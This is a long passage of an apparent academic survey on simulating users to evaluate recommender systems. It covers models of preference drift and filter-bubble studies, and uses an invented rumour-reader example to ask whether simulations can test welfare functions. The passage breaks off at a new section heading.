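| Same item every time | Taste converges on the item | Taste oscillates | Taste returns to its baseline |
| Highest predicted rating | Taste converges on the item that keeps coming up | Taste oscillates | Taste returns to its baseline |
| Softmax | Taste wanders among the items while ratings stay fairly steady | Taste often still oscillates | Taste returns to its baseline |

The oscillation arises because expectations lag behind experience. At first the recommended item exceeds the user's expectations, so taste moves towards it and ratings rise. Expectations then catch up, and a small disappointment now changes taste far more than a small pleasure does. If the user's taste already equals v, a pleasant surprise of 0.1 leaves it unchanged, while a disappointment of the same size pulls it towards −v and shrinks it by 2 percent. The lower ratings disappoint the user further,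 and the decline continues until hardly any preference is left. Eventually expectations fall so low that something pleases the user again.

Curmei and colleagues got similar patterns when the recommender could read tastes directly, so the differences come from the rules, not from errors in estimating tastes. They did not test the three rules on real platform data and don't claim that any of them fits it. They know of no evidence in psychology for the oscillation and say it may point to a weakness in their formula. The rule for hedonic adaptation also has a weakness, because the people in the experiments tired of a particular song or painting, whereas the equation pulls taste back to the baseline whatever the recommender shows.

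### A recommender with momentum

Curmei and colleagues used the mere-exposure users to show that two respectable measures, engagement and diversity, can both improve when a recommender shifts users' tastes. They measured engagement as the average rating, and diversity as how evenly a user's consumption is spread over different items. For users with fixed tastes, no other way of choosing items gives more diversity than softmax at the same average rating.

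Their alternative, a recommender "with momentum", works like softmax but shows only items that lie in the direction the user's taste has just moved. After watching the satire, the cooking fan has moved from (1, 0) to (1, 0.2). An item now qualifies only if its inner product with that movement, (0, 0.2), is positive. The baking clip at (2, 0) and the pastry masterclass at (4, 0) both score 0, so the recommender drops them. The satire scores 0.4 and stays, so after one step toward politics, the cooking fan is shown only politics.

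This recommender does worse than softmax when users have fixed tastes, but better on both engagement and diversity with mere-exposure users. These users' tastes drift towards what they see, and momentum keeps their tastes changing, so they see more kinds of item and like each kind while it is being shown.

Anyone comparing the two recommenders on these scores would choose the one with momentum. Curmei and colleagues call its deliberate changing of preferences "arguably" undesirable, but neither score measures it. An evaluator would notice the problem only if they already considered it bad to push users' tastes and decided to measure how much the recommender does so. The problem also depends on how the simulated users' preferences change. Under hedonic adaptation alone, tastes would settle at their baseline, and softmax would be optimal again.

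### Interest without limit

In the same paper, Curmei and colleagues criticise other researchers' simulated users for lacking a basis in psychology. Carroll and colleagues tested their detector of preference shifts on users who adopt "convenient" tastes, an idea from economics. Curmei and colleagues object that Carroll's group didn't discuss whether people behave this way with a recommender. An explicit psychological rule would have let Carroll's group work out when such users resemble, for instance, mere-exposure users. The detector learns from logs how tastes change, so it might work with other rules, but the published test doesn't show that it does. If people followed pure hedonic adaptation, there would be no lasting shifts for the detector to find.

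Curmei and colleagues also reject models that predict preferences can grow without limit. Under their three rules, a new taste is a weighted average of the old taste and some fixed point, so it stays bounded. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interests can grow without limit. The user sees five items at a time and clicks each with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ is the user's interest in that item. A click raises μ by a fixed amount, and not clicking lowers it by the same amount.

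Suppose that amount is 0.01. At an interest of 1, the user clicks 73 percent of the time, so each showing raises interest by about 0.005 on average. At an interest of 3, the click rate is 95 percent and the average gain is about 0.009. The steps get larger as interest grows and never stop, whereas under mere exposure they get smaller as taste approaches the item. Jiang and colleagues prove that under such conditions, interest in an item shown indefinitely goes to an extreme, even if the recommender picks at random.

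They conclude that the recommender can only speed up or slow down the process. In their simulation, the process ran fastest under a policy with information about which items reinforced interest most strongly. That policy also maximised clicks over the long run, so the best policy by engagement was the worst by their measure of harm. They suggest countering this by constantly adding new items, so that no single item comes up too often.

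The criticism from Curmei and colleagues applies to the version that Jiang and colleagues simulated, because real people's interest in a topic can't grow without limit. But Jiang and colleagues also extend their theory to interest with upper and lower limits, and the tendency towards extremes remains. It depends on the assumption that clicking increases interest and that no opposing effect, such as boredom, counteracts this.

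### Who creates the filter bubble?

Jiang and colleagues contributed to the debate over whether personalised recommendations confine people to a narrow range of content, known as a "filter bubble". Other researchers have simulated the problem with different user models and reached different conclusions.

| Simulation | Users | Main measure | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Clicks strengthen interest | How far a user's interests move from where they began | Interests become extreme under any recommender, at different speeds |
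| Aridor and colleagues | Tastes are fixed, but users are unsure what they will like | Distance between one item and the next | Recommendations make each user's consumption broader |
| Chaney and colleagues | Tastes are fixed, and users favour the top of the list | Overlap between the items of paired users | Retraining makes users more alike than is good for them |
| Mansoury and colleagues | Users accept items according to position | Genres in users' profiles | Profiles drift, and those of men and women converge |

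In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019), users narrow their own consumption. The items lie on a ring, and neighbouring items tend to have similar value for a user, so someone who enjoys one film expects to enjoy others like it. A cautious user can stay near an item even after a bad experience with it. In the paper's example with four items, the user tries item 0 and gets a value of −0.5. The user then expects −0.25 from each neighbour and −0.125 from the opposite item, but is less certain about the opposite item, whose variance is 0.94 compared with 0.75 for each neighbour. The user ranks items by expected value minus half the variance times γ, a measure of risk aversion (unrelated to the speed of change above). If γ is above 4/3, the user chooses a neighbour despite expecting less from it.

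A recommender in this world provides accurate information about how good items are in general. This makes distant items less risky to try, so users explore more widely. Because they all receive the same information, their choices also become more alike. When the values of neighbouring items are unrelated, users learn nothing about similar items from the ones they try, and the bubble disappears with or without recommendations. The benefit of recommendation therefore follows from the assumptions that users narrow their choices because they lack information and that the recommender supplies it truthfully.

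Aridor and colleagues also looked at how the diversity of a user's consumption relates to welfare, which they define as the average value of what the user consumed. Without recommendations, users who don't mind risk get less value when their consumption is more varied, because they jump to a distant part of the ring mainly after a disappointment. With recommendations, highly risk-averse users get more value when their consumption is more varied. So a designer who uses diversity as a stand-in for welfare could be right about some users and wrong about others in the same model.

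*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates users who know nearly everything about their own tastes but are strongly influenced by an item's position on the list. Users multiply an item's known value by its rank to the power −0.8, so the second item must be worth about 1.7 times as much as the first to be chosen. When the researchers trained each algorithm only once, users became slightly more alike, then returned to the level of similarity that an ideal recommender would produce. When they retrained the algorithms at every step on the resulting choices, all except random selection made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, with no matching gain in utility. Users' tastes never change in the simulation, so the result concerns only their behaviour.

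Position matters even more in Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*. They started with a million real film ratings by 6,040 people, then had simulated versions of those people accept recommendations for 20 rounds. The chance of accepting a film depends only on its rank, so a viewer who hates horror accepts a top-ranked horror film as readily as a fan would. The viewer's profile therefore gradually becomes a record of what the algorithm recommended. Popular films spread, and the profiles of women, the smaller group, moved towards the initial average of all users. Mansoury and colleagues say that only the system's picture of people's tastes changes, not the tastes themselves.

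Winecoff and colleagues warn against concluding from these four studies that recommenders cause bubbles when users are passive and cure them when users are merely uninformed. The studies also differ in their items, algorithms and measures, and any of these could explain the different results. Only one comparison is reasonably direct. Aridor and colleagues also measured the overlap between users, much as Chaney and colleagues did, and on that measure both found that recommendations make users more alike.

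### How one line reversed a result

The rebuilding of Chaney's simulation showed that the measure can decide the outcome even with the same users and algorithms. The disputed line of code determines which users are paired. To see why this matters, suppose Ana and Ben have very similar tastes and Ana and Carl don't, but the algorithm mistakenly represents Ana and Carl as similar. Each person has consumed ten items. A pair's overlap is the number of items they share divided by the number of different items they have consumed between them.

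| Pair | Shared items, tested / ideal | Overlap, tested / ideal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben, paired by true tastes | 4 / 8 | 0.25 / 0.67 | −0.42 |
| Ana and Carl, paired by the algorithm's estimate | 6 / 2 | 0.43 / 0.11 | +0.32 |

The same simulation can correctly show an algorithm making users less alike or more alike than the ideal, depending on how users are paired for comparison. An algorithm that misjudges tastes separates some users with similar tastes and groups some with different ones. Pairing users by their true tastes picks out those it separates, so it seems to make users less alike, while pairing them by the algorithm's own estimates picks out those it groups together, so it seems to make them more alike.

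Winecoff and colleagues ran 400 trials, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. When users were paired by their true tastes, the reversal occurred with content filtering, which matches items' attributes to users, and matrix factorisation, which infers hidden tastes from everyone's choices. Chaney and colleagues had also paired users at random, and all their algorithms except random selection still made users more alike than the ideal did. Unlike their claim about similar users, that finding doesn't depend on how similarity is defined.

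The word "diversity" causes similar trouble. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) separates the variety within one person's consumption from the differences between people's averages, and defines the filter-bubble effect as the second divided by the first. Suppose two users consume genres centred on −2 and 2, each with a variance of 1. The variance between their averages is 4, so the effect is 4. If recommendations of popular hits move the averages to −1 and 1, the effect falls to 1, although neither user's consumption has become any more varied. Roughly this happened in the paper's simulation with standard algorithms based on past consumption, where the bubble shrank because people became more alike. When the recommender instead offered the most popular items from every genre, each person's consumption also became more varied.

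The verdict can also depend on which comparison is made. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates shoppers and music listeners who follow recommendations with a set probability and otherwise choose for themselves. With that probability held fixed, each user's variety fell over time under every algorithm. Yet users who followed recommendations more often had consumed a wider variety by the end of the runs, so a comparison made only at that point would suggest that recommenders broaden people's habits. Following recommendations more often mainly raised the level from which variety declined. The decline may partly reflect the rule for independent choices, since users draw 80 percent of their options from general hits and their own past favourites.

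Winecoff and colleagues recommend that researchers agree on a few core measures and report them alongside any new ones, use standard implementations, and publish their code. They had needed months to reproduce the main results of two well-documented simulations. To make this easier, the same group built a Python toolkit, described in *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021). The toolkit keeps users' actual preferences separate from the algorithm's predictions of them, and researchers can swap the users, items, algorithm or measures without rewriting the rest. Lucherini and colleagues also surveyed 15 earlier simulations and found that 12 used purpose-built software and that the measures were rarely consistent between studies.

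T-RECS deliberately includes only a few measures, on the expectation that researchers will add their own. It therefore makes disagreements easier to trace but doesn't prevent them. Shared code also can't show which model of the user is right, because many groups could run the same wrong rule and get the same results.

### Habits, plans and labels

A recent simulation of compulsive use illustrates how much can depend on the population. In Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, each user values an action in two ways, by habit and by planning ahead:

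value = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value.

Suppose habit gives scrolling a value of 5, planning gives it −2 because of the after-effects, and both give a walk a value of 1. If planning has weight β and habit has weight 1 − β, scrolling is worth 5 − 7β, and the user prefers it to a walk whenever β is below about 0.57. This user acts on a weighted average of the two values, whereas in Kleinberg's model an impulsive self can overrule a reflective one.

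Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user, using the same recommender, which maximised engagement. Users for whom most content was addictive mostly became addicted, while users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform, which counts as healthy. The designers had set how addictive the content was for each group.

They then added a module that earns a reward when users avoid content and a penalty when they stay too long. Addiction fell, but many users left altogether. When both modules learned from every interaction, more users settled into a "balanced" pattern of alternating between social media and healthy activities, which Livella and colleagues consider the best design. Yet they describe leaving as healthier behaviour in the earlier case and as a sustainability concern in this one. Whether the balanced outcome is better for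 users than quitting depends on the rewards and labels the designers gave each state. The simulation can show which design leads to which state, for example that addiction falls when the engagement module learns more slowly.

### Do the rules match anyone?

Researchers can at least check a model of how users choose against records of what people did. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, used film ratings from 2,461 people to test 14 common choice models with five recommendation algorithms. The simulated users began with the real users' histories and then chose from ten recommendations in each of 24 monthly rounds. The researchers compared the results with the films the real users went on to rate.

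No model suited everyone. With one widely used algorithm, ItemKNN, the best model by genre similarity was the best for only 26 percent of users. It uses the same formula as Mansoury and colleagues, in which the chance of accepting a film falls exponentially with its rank. The ranking of the models also changed with the measure:

| Choice model, with ItemKNN | Expected films per round | Rounds with at least one correct film | Similarity of genres |
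|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, steep | 0.3 | 1.6% | 0.871 |
| Exponential, gentle | 1.2 | 2.3% | 0.859 |
| Always the top two | 2 | 2.5% | 0.852 |
| Logarithmic, generous | 3.4 | 3.4% | 0.842 |

If simulated users decide on each film separately, the formulas give the expected number of films they pick. These numbers suggest that the models' results depend on how many films the users pick and have little to do with realism. Picking more films gives users more chances to hit a correct one, while users who pick almost nothing keep the genre profile from their real history, which also makes up much of the real profile at the end. The model that came out best on genres had users who were far too inactive, since the real users rated about two films a month.

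Ungruh and colleagues then gave each user whichever model had fitted that user best. Genre similarity improved only slightly, for instance from 0.873 to 0.878 with one algorithm. Even this gain may be overstated, because they selected and judged the models using the same period of real behaviour.

A rule that fits someone now may stop fitting later. The same researchers examined this for young people in *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025), using the music histories of 1,262 listeners who were between 12 and 25 at the start. Their simulated listeners favour genres they have heard often or recently. Each past play has a weight of t^(−d), where t is the number of hours since the play. With d = 0.3, a play from 100 hours ago counts a quarter as much as one from an hour ago, and with d = 0.8 it counts a fortieth as much. The researchers chose the best d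 for each person from six months of listening, then simulated another four years.

Younger real listeners moved further from their original tastes, and the 13-year-olds began to diverge almost at once, though the figures for the youngest are rough because the sample included only 23 twelve-year-olds and 42 thirteen-year-olds. Age had no overall effect in the simulation, because its rule can reweight what a listener has already heard but contains nothing about growing up. This also matters for detecting preference shifts, since a recommender that merely keeps up with a teenager's changing taste will appear to have caused the change if the simulated baseline leaves out adolescence.

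## Is it circular to test values in a world built from them?

Researchers can compare a simulated user's choices with records of what people did. They have no such record for the welfare function, the formula that scores how good an outcome is for users, because a platform's logs don't show how well anyone's life went. The designers write both the simulated users and this formula, then use them to judge recommender policies. One can reasonably ask whether such a test could ever reveal that their idea of welfare was wrong.

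### A reader who enjoys rumours

An invented example makes the problem easier to see. A recommender shows a simulated news reader one story a day for 30 days, and the reader opens every one. Some stories are accurate reports. The others repeat a false rumour that the town's tap water is poisoned. The reader's hidden state is a single number c, the reader's confidence in the rumour, which starts at 0 and can rise to 1. The designers chose these rules:

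- Enjoyment of a report = 0.6
- Enjoyment of a rumour story = 0.2 + 0.8c
- After a rumour story, new c = c + 0.2(1 − c)
- After a report, new c = 0.8c

The welfare function is total enjoyment over the 30 days, so the accuracy of the reader's beliefs doesn't count. A designer could easily leave accuracy out, because ratings measure enjoyment and there seems to be no danger that rumours will win when a report is three times as enjoyable on the first day.

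| Day | Enjoyment that day, reports / rumours | Total so far, reports / rumours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.6 / 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.60 / 0.67 | 3.0 / 2.3 |
| 9 | 0.60 / 0.87 | 5.4 / 5.5 |
| 30 | 0.60 / 1.00 | 18.0 / 26.0 |

Rumours become more enjoyable as the reader comes to believe them. Showing only rumours scores higher than any other policy, with a total of 26.0 against 18.0 for reports, and it leaves the reader 99.9 percent sure that the water is poisoned.

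### The charge in four steps

The charge of circularity runs as follows:

1. The user model, the welfare function and the policy together determine the verdict on the policy.
2. The designers stipulated the user model and the welfare function.
3. A result that follows from stipulations cannot count against them.
4. So no verdict from the simulation can count against the user model or the welfare function.

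Premise 1 is true of the news reader, since the figure of 26.0 is plain arithmetic. Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, argue that simulations that use random numbers are no exception, even though nobody knows the draws in advance. In their view, people learn about the world either by observing it, which includes experimenting on it, or by inferring something from what they already know, and running a simulation is only the second. The result will be practically the same whether the random numbers come from a Geiger counter, a roulette wheel or a formula that imitates chance, so a researcher learns nothing from it about the counter or the wheel.

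An average over more random samples tends to settle closer to a fixed value. For example, π/4, which is about 0.7854, can be estimated by averaging a function at random points. Two runs with 100 points gave 0.816 and 0.773, and two with 10,000 points gave 0.785 and 0.787. Likewise, if a simulated news reader's confidence moved by a partly random amount each day, the average over thousands of such readers would settle near a value already fixed by the simulation's formulas.

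Premise 2 is only partly true of many testbeds, because researchers often estimate some of the user model's parameters from data. Comparing the model with those data may well provide evidence against it, but running the simulation afterwards adds no further observations. Even when researchers fit the user model to data, they usually still stipulate the welfare function.

Premise 3 is false. If an argument is valid and its conclusion is unacceptable, at least one of its assumptions must be wrong, and mathematicians often refute assumptions this way. Suppose a designer is confident that nobody is best off with a feed that convinces them of a dangerous falsehood. If the simulation shows that the welfare function ranks such a feed first, the designer has evidence against the welfare function.

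The conclusion therefore needs a qualification. No simulation result can count against the designers' assumptions *by itself*. Someone must also have a reason to reject the result, other than the welfare function's own score.

This also separates harmless deduction from begging the question. "If readers respond like this and only enjoyment matters, rumours are best" is harmless because its conclusion is contained in its premises, as in any proof. "The rumour feed raised readers' welfare by 44 percent, so it is safe to maximise enjoyment" begs the question, because the 44 percent is a gain in welfare only if enjoyment is the right measure. Both sentences rest on the same run and the same arithmetic, so the designer's mistake is using the run as evidence that enjoyment is safe to maximise.

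### Is a simulation run an experiment?

Some philosophers think simulation is closer to experiment than this account suggests. If they are right, a simulation run might provide evidence of its own. Part of the disagreement is about what "experiment" means. Beisbart and Norton point out that people sometimes use the word for any activity with an unknown outcome, which would include finding the square root of 234,398. They reserve it for acting on some part of the world to see how it behaves.

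Other philosophers focus on how researchers come to trust a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) describes two accounts. Eric Winsberg argues that simulation techniques gain credibility much as laboratory instruments do, through a long history of use and refinement. Wendy Parker compares the strategies experimenters use to gain confidence in their results with those available to people who run simulations. She also borrows the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, in which a result supports a hypothesis only if the simulation would have been unlikely to produce that result had the hypothesis been false.

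This standard applies to the news reader whether or not simulations count as experiments. The run is a severe test of the hypothesis that, for this reader and this score, rumours beat reports, because a correctly written program would not have printed 26.0 and 18.0 if the hypothesis were false. It does not test whether enjoyment is an adequate measure of welfare, since the program would have printed the same numbers either way.

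Winsberg's account gives simulated users less support than it gives simulations in physics. An engineer who simulates airflow starts from equations with a long record of success. The encyclopedia notes Parker's criticism that Winsberg's conditions fit such cases better than the social sciences, where modellers often have no established theory to start from. Designers of simulated users lack such a theory too, and can choose among several conflicting rules for how tastes change. Even a careful replication can reverse a result by changing one line of a measure.

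Winecoff and colleagues want researchers to hold recommender simulations to the standards of experiments, but they distinguish two purposes. One is to predict what would happen in a particular real system, which requires realism in the relevant respects. In the 1950s, for example, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working hydraulic model of San Francisco Bay to find out whether a dam would improve the water supply. The engineers calibrated it carefully with measurements from the bay, and their tests suggested that the dam would not help and would cause an ecological disaster.

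Thomas Schelling's model of segregation serves the other purpose. Squares of two colours occupy a board, and each prefers some neighbours of its own colour. Even a mild preference leads to a segregated board. Winecoff and colleagues note that the setup hardly resembles a real city. It still shows that one simple preference is enough to produce segregation, and realistic detail might only have obscured this.

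Schelling's result doesn't depend on a formula for whether segregation is good or bad, since anyone can see the pattern on the board. If he had defined residents' welfare as the number of neighbours who share their colour, the segregated board would have scored very well, but it would have been circular to present that score as evidence that segregation benefits the residents. The news reader also illustrates a mechanism that doesn't depend on a welfare function. If repetition creates belief and belief makes rumours more enjoyable, a policy that maximises enjoyment may end up showing only rumours.

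### Can anyone validate the reader?

A designer can't easily answer the charge of circularity by showing that the simulated reader is accurate. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, explain why accuracy is hard to show even for models of groundwater and rock. Such models always include inputs that scientists know only partly and assumptions that they can't check separately. When a prediction fails, it may be unclear which part of the model is wrong. Even a correct prediction doesn't prove the model accurate, since a different model might have predicted the same thing, or two errors might have cancelled out.

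A second simulated reader illustrates this. It uses the same formulas as the news reader, but with "taste for scary stories" in place of "confidence in the rumour". This reader never believes the rumour about the water but gradually learns to enjoy the genre. Both readers give the same ratings on every day under every policy, so a platform could not tell from any record of ratings whether its customers had been seriously misled, like the first reader, or had picked up a harmless hobby, like the second.

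Success with past data is also a weak guide to the future. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five groundwater models that researchers had later checked against events, and none had predicted them accurately. They conclude that observations can confirm a model to varying degrees but never prove it true. Not all modellers accept such a strict view. Rykiel (1996) found that ecologists often contradict one another about validation. Some call it essential, others consider it impossible, and others say that models can only be invalidated.

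The welfare function presents a problem before any testing begins, because people who disagree about what makes a life go well will disagree about what to measure. A hydrologist whose model predicts a water level can eventually measure the water, but if a designer's formula gives a reader's welfare as 26.0, nobody can look up the true value. Bullock's *Levins and the Lure of Artificial Worlds* makes a similar distinction using a program that works out whether a rug fits a room. If the program checks the geometric fit, it seems to be simply calculating the answer, because the theory of shapes is settled. There is no such theory of whether a rug suits a room aesthetically, so nobody would expect a program to answer that reliably.

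Researchers in artificial life, who build programs that imitate living things, have faced the same problem. *Empiricism in Artificial Life* (Silverman and Bullock, 2004) discusses whether these programs can supply data about life without prior agreement on what life is. Simulated welfare raises a similar question, complicated by the fact that people's interests depend on how welfare is defined.

### How a deduction can change someone's mind

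Simulation can still help people think about values, because they rarely see everything that follows from what they believe. In *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments*, Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock (2000) suggest treating simulations as thought experiments whose consequences follow from their premises, but not obviously. Beisbart and Norton also accept that an inference can produce new knowledge when nobody knew the result before, even if it has too many steps for a person to follow. They mention Thomas Hales's proof about the densest way to pack spheres, for which a computer solved about 100,000 optimisation problems.

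Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021), in *The computational philosophy*, go further and argue that philosophers should use simulations for many of the same reasons that they use thought experiments, and that simulations are better for some purposes. One advantage here is that a program has to apply a definition of welfare to every feed the policy tries, including ones the programmer would never have thought of. "A reader's welfare is how much the reader enjoys the news" sounds plausible, but a philosopher testing it by thought experiment might imagine only one pleasant morning with a newspaper.

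Suppose the designer sees the result and rejects it. The obvious repair is to subtract a penalty for false belief:

welfare each day = enjoyment − w × confidence in the rumour at the end of the day.

The designer first tries w = 0.2, which feels about right. Rumours still win, by 20.8 to 18.0. Reports win only if w is above 0.31, and at w = 0.5 they win by 18.0 to 13.0. So the designer has also learned how much weight accuracy needs before it changes the decision.

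Then a colleague adds a third kind of item, word puzzles, which have an enjoyment of 0.7 and don't change beliefs. With w = 0.5, a feed of only puzzles scores 21.0 and beats both kinds of news. Its reader believes nothing false about the water but has learned nothing about the town. The designer must now decide whether accurate belief means having true beliefs or merely avoiding false ones, a question that hadn't come up with the original formula.

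Philosophers use John Rawls's term "reflective equilibrium" for moving back and forth like this between general principles and judgements about cases, revising whichever seems less secure. Simulation can help by supplying cases. Bullock similarly describes simulation's general role as a way to re-examine one's theoretical commitments, and he doesn't regard the results as data about the world. The biologist John Maynard Smith used simulation in this way. In 1973 he and George Price explored a model of animal conflict with a simple program, and within a year he could analyse similar models mathematically.

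Oreskes and colleagues object to modellers who keep adjusting a model until it fits the data and then call the fit a successful test. A designer who raises w until reports win has done much the same with values, and can't then cite that result as a discovery. The revised formula becomes more credible only if it also gives acceptable results in cases that weren't used to choose w. It arguably failed in one such case, the puzzle feed.

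### Where the correction comes from

Two designers could look at the same output and draw opposite conclusions. One is a hedonist, who believes that only enjoyment makes a life go well, and so accepts the rumour feed as best for a reader with no other concerns. The other thinks being deceived is bad for people even if they enjoy it. They agree on every number, so the simulation can't settle their dispute.

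Even the hedonist has reason for doubt, because real people who think their water is poisoned worry and spend money on bottled water, while the simulated reader does neither. The hedonist knows this from life outside the program, which is also how the other designer knows that being deceived is bad.

The designers also have to notice the result. If the program reports only the total, they see 26.0 against 18.0 and may well take this as a success. If they look at c, they will find a reader who has come to believe a falsehood. But if they had built the double, with its taste for scary stories, they could inspect everything and find only a growing taste that the feed satisfies well. As with Bob and Diana, only the meaning of the numbers differs. The word "confidence" alarms people because they already know that confidence in a falsehood is bad.

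Anyone evaluating the recommender with momentum would face the same problem. A team could sensibly automate the check with an alarm that goes off whenever c exceeds, say, 0.5. But someone would first have to decide that false belief matters and where to set the limit, so the alarm would depend on a judgement from outside the simulation.

A simulation can therefore show which outcomes a welfare function rates as good in a given world, but whether those ratings are wrong is a separate question. Bullock's analysis suggests that even the first task takes work, because building a complicated simulation is much easier than understanding why it behaves as it does. If a team can't explain why the rumour feed won, it can't tell whether the result comes from the welfare function, the rule for belief or a mistake in the program. Oreskes and colleagues say that models are "most useful when they are used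 to challenge existing formulations". For a welfare function, this means looking for the outcomes that its authors would find hardest to defend.

### Users that nobody resembles

One way to look for such outcomes is to simulate users without trying to make them realistic. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (Yao, Halpern and colleagues, 2020) uses very simple or extreme users as probes. A "lazy" user always takes the top recommendation, a "uniform" user picks at random, and others strongly prefer or avoid popular items. Yao and colleagues argue that building a realistic user is at least as hard as building a good recommender, whereas a probe only has to bring out one aspect of the recommender's behaviour.

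Simulating users without preferences is useful because any systematic trend in what they consume can't come from their tastes. Yao and colleagues tried this on a large commercial recommender that chose from millions of items. They started each user with one random item, which on average was at about the 50th percentile of popularity. The recommender immediately moved them to much more popular items, an average jump of 33.5 percentile points, and after 50 steps they were at about the 83rd percentile. In between, users varied more than the average suggests, with popularity rising over the simulation for 41 percent of them and falling for most of the others.

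They then simulated users who strongly avoided popular items. Even these users received slightly more popular items at the first step, and over time they drifted towards items of middling popularity. Users who strongly preferred popular items quickly reached the most popular ones, wherever they had started. So the recommender did respond to preferences, but it was slow to accommodate users with unusual ones.

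The circularity objection is weaker here. Yao and colleagues invented the users, but the recommender was a real system whose behaviour they didn't know in advance. By Beisbart and Norton's definition, this seems to count as an experiment on the recommender, with the simulated users as part of the apparatus, like the artificial tone an engineer uses to test an amplifier. Researchers can also measure an item's popularity without a theory of welfare.

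A team could also use probes to test its real news recommender. One probe could open a single rumour and then click at random, while the team counts how many of the next 50 recommended stories are rumours. If 40 are, the recommender has treated one click as a lasting interest. Another probe could believe every story immediately, to test whether the recommender ever leads such a person back to accurate reports. Hardly anyone is that gullible, but a platform with millions of readers will have some who come close. Yao and colleagues make the same argument about a food recommender that might encourage a few susceptible people to skip meals for dessert.

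A probe shows what a recommender can do to a person, but not how often that happens or what the recommender ought to do. Yao and colleagues leave open what kind of path a recommender should create. They ask, for instance, whether popular items are a reasonable default for people whose preferences are barely known. With the welfare function removed from the test, people have to judge the outcome directly.

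### Train on one reader, test on another

Another safeguard is to train a policy on one kind of user and test it on a different kind. The news reader so far has been credulous. A sceptical reader could follow the same rules, except that each rumour moves confidence a fifth of the way towards 0.25 instead of 1. For this reader, rumours never bring more than 0.4 of enjoyment, so a policy trained on sceptical readers learns to show only reports.

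| Policy | Score with credulous reader | Score with sceptical reader |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on credulous reader (all rumours) | 26.0 | 11.0 |
| Trained on sceptical reader (all reports) | 18.0 | 18.0 |

The rumour policy looked excellent on the reader it was trained on but did badly on the other. A team that doesn't know which reader its customers resemble has learned that the choice between rumours and reports depends on how belief responds to repetition, which it can then study. If it has to decide immediately, reports are safer because their worst score is 18.0, compared with 11.0 for rumours.

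This method tests the user model but not the welfare function. If reports were duller, with an enjoyment of 0.35, they would total 10.5, and rumours would score higher with both readers. Although the readers are very different, their agreement would not strongly confirm this ranking, because both totals come from the same formula. That formula ignores accuracy, so the ranking would be the same however much accuracy matters.

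Larger comparisons have the same limit. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* evaluated eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. Users' tastes were fixed in some environments, while in another they grew with exposure and users could become bored. Recommenders that did better on past data also tended to do better in live simulation across a range of environments, which suggests that this finding doesn't depend on a single user model. The link between performance and catalogue coverage, however, varied between environments. But the study measured performance in every environment by the average rating of the recommended items, so adding more environments could not have revealed something important that ratings leave out.

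The equivalent test for values is to keep the reader fixed and score the same 30 days with several welfare functions. If reports score best under all of them, the team can choose reports without settling which function is right. If the rankings differ, the team knows which question about values it has to answer. This is probably the most useful way to use a simulator when the welfare function is disputed, although it covers only the functions that someone thought to include.

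### Which errors can a simulation expose?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parker wants an account of the standard errors that can arise in simulations and how to look for each. The news reader example suggests a list, starting with coding mistakes, which are the easiest to deal with. Babuška and Oden (2006) argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that researchers can check with high confidence that a program solves its equations correctly, and that the main obstacle to reliable predictions is finding out whether the equations describe reality.

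Even a coding error can go unnoticed if the result is welcome. Suppose a programmer types 0.02 instead of 0.2 in the rule that raises belief. Confidence then grows so slowly that rumours total only 11.8 over the 30 days, and reports win. The designer expected reports to win, so nobody has an obvious reason to check, and the flaw in the welfare function also stays hidden. Comparing the program's output with a hand calculation would reveal the error.

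The other errors need more than a check of the code:

| Error | Example with the news reader | Can simulation alone expose it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding slip | The program uses 0.02 instead of 0.2 | Often, if test runs include a case with a known answer | The intended formulas, and ideally a second program written independently |
| Unintended optimum | A feed of nothing but rumours gets the top score | It can find the optimum, but not show that it is bad | Someone who inspects the outcome and has grounds to reject it |
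| Fragile parameter | Reports win if their enjoyment is 0.87 instead of 0.6 | Yes, by varying the number, as with the sensitivity τ in the chocolate and kale environment | Measurements that show which value is realistic |
| Wrong choice model | The reader opens every story, but real people skip many | No, although trying other models shows whether it matters | Records of what people chose and what else they could have chosen |
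| Wrong transition model | The reader becomes credulous, but real people become sceptical | No, although testing on a different reader shows whether it matters | Studies that follow people's beliefs as their feeds change |
| Wrong welfare function | Enjoyment counts and accuracy doesn't | No, it can only show what the function approves | Arguments about what is good for people, including the views of those affected |
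| Omitted harm | The program has no variable for belief, or for neighbours who hear the rumour from the reader | No, because no output represents the harm | Complaints, interviews and research on people outside the simulation |

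## Do users fitted to data or played by language models escape the designers' assumptions?

Designers who distrust their own rules for how people behave can try to get better ones from data. A neural network can estimate from millions of sessions how quickly people tire of a topic, and a language model may have learned much the same from what people write about being bored. Both methods leave designers with fewer rules to make up, but designers may still have to decide what counts as good for the user.

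### Users fitted to logs

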